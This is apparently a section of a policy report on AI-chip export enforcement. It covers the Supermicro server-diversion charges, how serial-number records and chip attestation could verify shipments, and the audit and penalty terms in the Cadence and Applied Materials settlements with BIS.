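### The charges

| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position by October 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro | Has pleaded not guilty and left the board |
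| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in the Taiwan office | Has not appeared in court |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8; sentencing in September 2027 |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the roles, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, covers the later developments. In March all three faced charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and of conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Sun's guilty plea doesn't prove anything against Liaw or Chang, but he could testify to a jury as an admitted participant.

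Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which court papers call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1, which sent them on to China. The servers contained Nvidia's B200 and H200 chips, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*.

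Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some reports, including *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), treat all of them as diverted. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and "massive quantities" over the whole period, but it gives no total. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers, but an FBI official spoke of "hundreds". B200 servers cost more, which may explain the gap.

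Those few weeks came just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for shipments to Southeast Asia. In January 2025, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS probably had no license application to review, because it did not require licenses for most buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand until November 2026.

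Supermicro said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it had a "robust compliance program". It put Liaw and Chang on leave and stopped working with Sun. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director when prosecutors charged him.

The size of the account makes the company's position harder to accept without evidence. Company-1 brought in about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), and managers usually know their largest customers. Supermicro's accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over concerns about its internal controls, according to Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The resignation is weak evidence against the company's position, because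 financial controls and export controls are different systems with different staff.

### The record each server should match

Prosecutors allege that the group deceived Supermicro's compliance auditors in August 2025 and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors later, in a check that *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. The control that should have protected both checks is an unbroken record that connects each machine in the room to one sale and one shipment. It could work like this:

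1. When the manufacturer builds a server, it records the server's serial number together with the identity of every chip inside.
2. It attaches that list to the invoice and the shipping papers.
3. The inspector gets the list from the manufacturer, not from the buyer, and chooses which servers to examine.
4. The inspector turns on each chosen server and has its chips sign a random number, as in the location checks described earlier.
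5. The inspector compares the chips' identities with the list.

The fourth step matters most because labels are easy to copy. It takes more effort in a warehouse than in a data center, since the inspector needs a power supply and a technician to start the machine. But the inspector would not have to start many. If a fifth of a large stock were missing or fake, checking 14 servers chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

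The shipping list needs protection when the suspects work for the seller, because an executive who can get false paperwork approved might also be able to change the list. Nvidia has its own record of the chips it sold to Supermicro, so an inspector could compare the two companies' lists.

The buyer's electricity supply is a cruder check, as it was with Megaspeed. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, which would need roughly 80 megawatts. Prosecutors say Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Some buyers have to wait for a building to be ready, but few can afford to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. An auditor could have asked where the servers would run, then checked with the power company whether the site would have enough electricity.

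### How investigators build proof

To convict Liaw, prosecutors must show that he agreed to a scheme to send servers to China and knew it was illegal. No single kind of record is likely to prove both.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and end-user statements | Who claimed that the servers were for Company-1 | Whether that person knew the claim was false |
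| Shipping records | Where the boxes went, and who arranged it | What was in the boxes, if someone misdescribed them |
| Messages | What the defendants knew and planned | Whether they carried out the plan |
| Serial numbers | That a server found in one place is the one sold for another | Who moved it |

Investigators put these together for particular shipments. They might start with an order for 200 servers, find the freight company's record of 200 boxes leaving Southeast Asia a week after delivery, and then look for messages about that quantity. Prosecutors say the defendants and their associates used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China they should go and how to hide the scheme. On its own, Liaw's message about May 13 is much weaker evidence than a message that gives a delivery address in China, because a lawful buyer would also hurry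 to beat a new license requirement.

The Justice Department's announcement did not mention any servers recovered or serial numbers matched in China. If prosecutors have neither, they can still rely on shipping records and witnesses. A recovered server would be stronger evidence, because the defense could not blame a clerical error in the shipping records.

Auditors see only the records they are given. If the same people prepared the order, the end-user statement and the inventory, those records will agree even if all of them are false. Investigators can also get copies from the freight company, the landlord and the bank, which have little reason to support a false story, but this takes longer. Prosecutors announced the charges about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, and the servers may have been working in China for most of that time.

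Within two weeks of the Supermicro indictment, the Justice Department also charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". That statement covers only Nvidia's own sales. Prosecutors can bring a conspiracy charge even if no chip reaches China, because the charge depends on an agreement to break the law.

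Unlike the alleged smugglers in the Thai case, who had to get past a seller's KYC checks from outside, Liaw and Chang worked for the seller and allegedly helped prepare the false records that got Company-1's orders approved. KYC checks are a poor defense against a company's own executives. A better defense is to have large orders approved by someone who does not report to the sales department and whose pay does not depend on the sale.

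More cases are pending. Around the start of October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on allegations that he smuggled more than $300 million in servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, was the exporter in the July 2025 settlement that depended on the meaning of "knowing". Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* explains that Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and $95 million in civil penalties, but the combined total was $140 million because the two agencies credited part of each penalty against the other. The company also pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

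According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent about $45 million worth of products to a customer called CSCC between 2015 and 2020. BIS concluded that CSCC was another name for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

BIS drew much of its proof from Cadence's own files. CSCC's address in the customer database did not exist, but it closely matched a real one on the university's campus. An expense report named the university as the customer, and a technician described an installation site as a "military based campus". In 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no barred user was involved, and it kept selling for more than a year. An audit that compared repair visits with customers' addresses would probably have found the university,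 but one that looked for the letter might not have.

Cadence's lawyers stopped CSCC's account in 2020, and the company then moved CSCC's software and designs to a related firm, Phytium. A Cadence manager who knew that the two were "the same customer" prepared a separate audit letter for each, then emailed both letters to one person. An auditor who saw only the replies could have counted them as two independent confirmations.

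From 2021, the chip equipment maker Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. SMIC was on the Entity List, but Applied's trade staff, using a test from customs law, believed that enough work in South Korea made the machines foreign and that no license was needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC and staff manually released those that passed a checklist based on the wrong test. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the checklist would have found nothing wrong.

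Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the rules, and BIS accepted in its order that the company had misunderstood them. BIS still imposed the highest civil penalty the law allows, twice the value of the goods. BIS usually settles for less, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

### What the companies have to audit and report

| Term | Cadence | Applied Materials |
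|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |
| Who audits | The company ("internal audits") | The company ("internal audits") |
| How often | Twice, for the years starting September 1, 2025 and 2026 | Twice, for calendar years 2026 and 2027 |
| What the audits cover | Everything it exports under the EAR, including its oversight of the Chinese subsidiary | Chipmaking equipment sent to China or moved within it |
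| Reports due | March 1, 2027 and 2028 | July 1, 2027 and 2028 |
| If the audits are late | Its export licenses are at risk | Its licenses are at risk, and BIS can ban it from exporting for three years |

Each company has to carry out its own audits and so bears the cost, although BIS did not specify who pays or name an outside auditor in either order. The audits must follow a sample module that BIS publishes for export compliance programs. Each company must send the results and supporting materials to its local BIS enforcement office. If an audit finds an actual or potential violation, the company must also promptly send the export documents.

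Applied agreed to certify the audits to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every year, according to the agency's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). It must also keep training its staff and running an anonymous hotline. The employees and executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company.

### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS before the government learns of it. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, as revised in September 2024, doing so halves the maximum starting figure for a civil penalty.

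| Type of case | Company disclosed first | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

For large transactions, the legal maximum penalty is twice the transaction's value. BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors, such as the quality of the company's compliance program. Neither order mentions a voluntary disclosure. If Applied had made one, the starting figure would have been at most about $126 million instead of $252 million. Disclosure to BIS doesn't rule out prosecution, because the Justice Department has its own disclosure policy.

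The discount may not be large enough to persuade a company that thinks only about money. Suppose an egregious sale was worth $10 million. Disclosure would mean a penalty of up to $10 million, and silence would risk up to $20 million:

expected penalty if silent = chance of discovery × $20 million

On these figures, staying silent costs a company less on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%. BIS has tried to change this by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a higher penalty. Companies also have reason to disclose because they risk prosecution, loss of export privileges, and being reported by an employee.

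Audits required by a settlement make BIS more likely to learn of violations, because the company must send it the documents for any violation the audit finds. The orders also let the company disclose those violations voluntarily. BIS did not say whether it would give full credit for a voluntary disclosure when the company already had to hand over the documents.

### How far BIS can rely on these audits

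The auditors work for the company they are auditing. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, calls Cadence's audits "independent", but BIS did not use that word in its order. DLA Piper also notes that the Justice Department did not require a compliance monitor, an outsider who watches the company and reports to the government. Under the department's policy, monitors "must only be imposed when they are necessary". A third-party assessment organization (3PAO) also depends on fees from the company it audits, but it is a separate firm and can lose its accreditation.

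Even outside auditors can get too close to the people they check. Scannell reports an allegation that one of Supermicro's compliance auditors was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for when he should have been auditing Company-1. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself and having the company pay through BIS.

Applied's audits cover only equipment sent to or within China, which leaves a gap that the Supermicro case illustrates. If a front company in Singapore ordered a machine, ostensibly for its own use, and then sent it to Shanghai, Applied's records would show a sale to Singapore, and an auditor who picked transactions by destination would miss it. Cadence's audits cover all destinations, so they would at least include such a sale.

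Applied's violations ended in 2022 but its first audit year began in 2026, so the ordered audits also do not cover the years between. If either company committed a violation on the first day of its first audit year, BIS might not learn of it for 18 months, unless the auditors found it early.

The order sets no specific penalty for a false audit. BIS can activate Applied's three-year export ban if the company pays late or submits the audits late, but the order does not list a false audit submitted on time as grounds for doing so. BIS would probably have to bring a new case. It would have good grounds, because lying to BIS violates the EAR and lying to a federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. BIS could also argue that a false audit breaks the settlement, which would put the company's licenses at risk. But it would first have to discover the lie, and most of the information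 it receives comes from the company.

The audits are most useful for a company that made an honest mistake, as Applied says it did. A competent auditor who compared its checklist with the EAR would have found that the test is not in the regulations. Audits would be much less effective against the kind of scheme prosecutors describe at Supermicro, where senior people allegedly supplied the false records. An order for a server maker would need to cover every destination and require outside auditors to start up randomly chosen servers at customers' sites. BIS is not known to have ordered such an audit.
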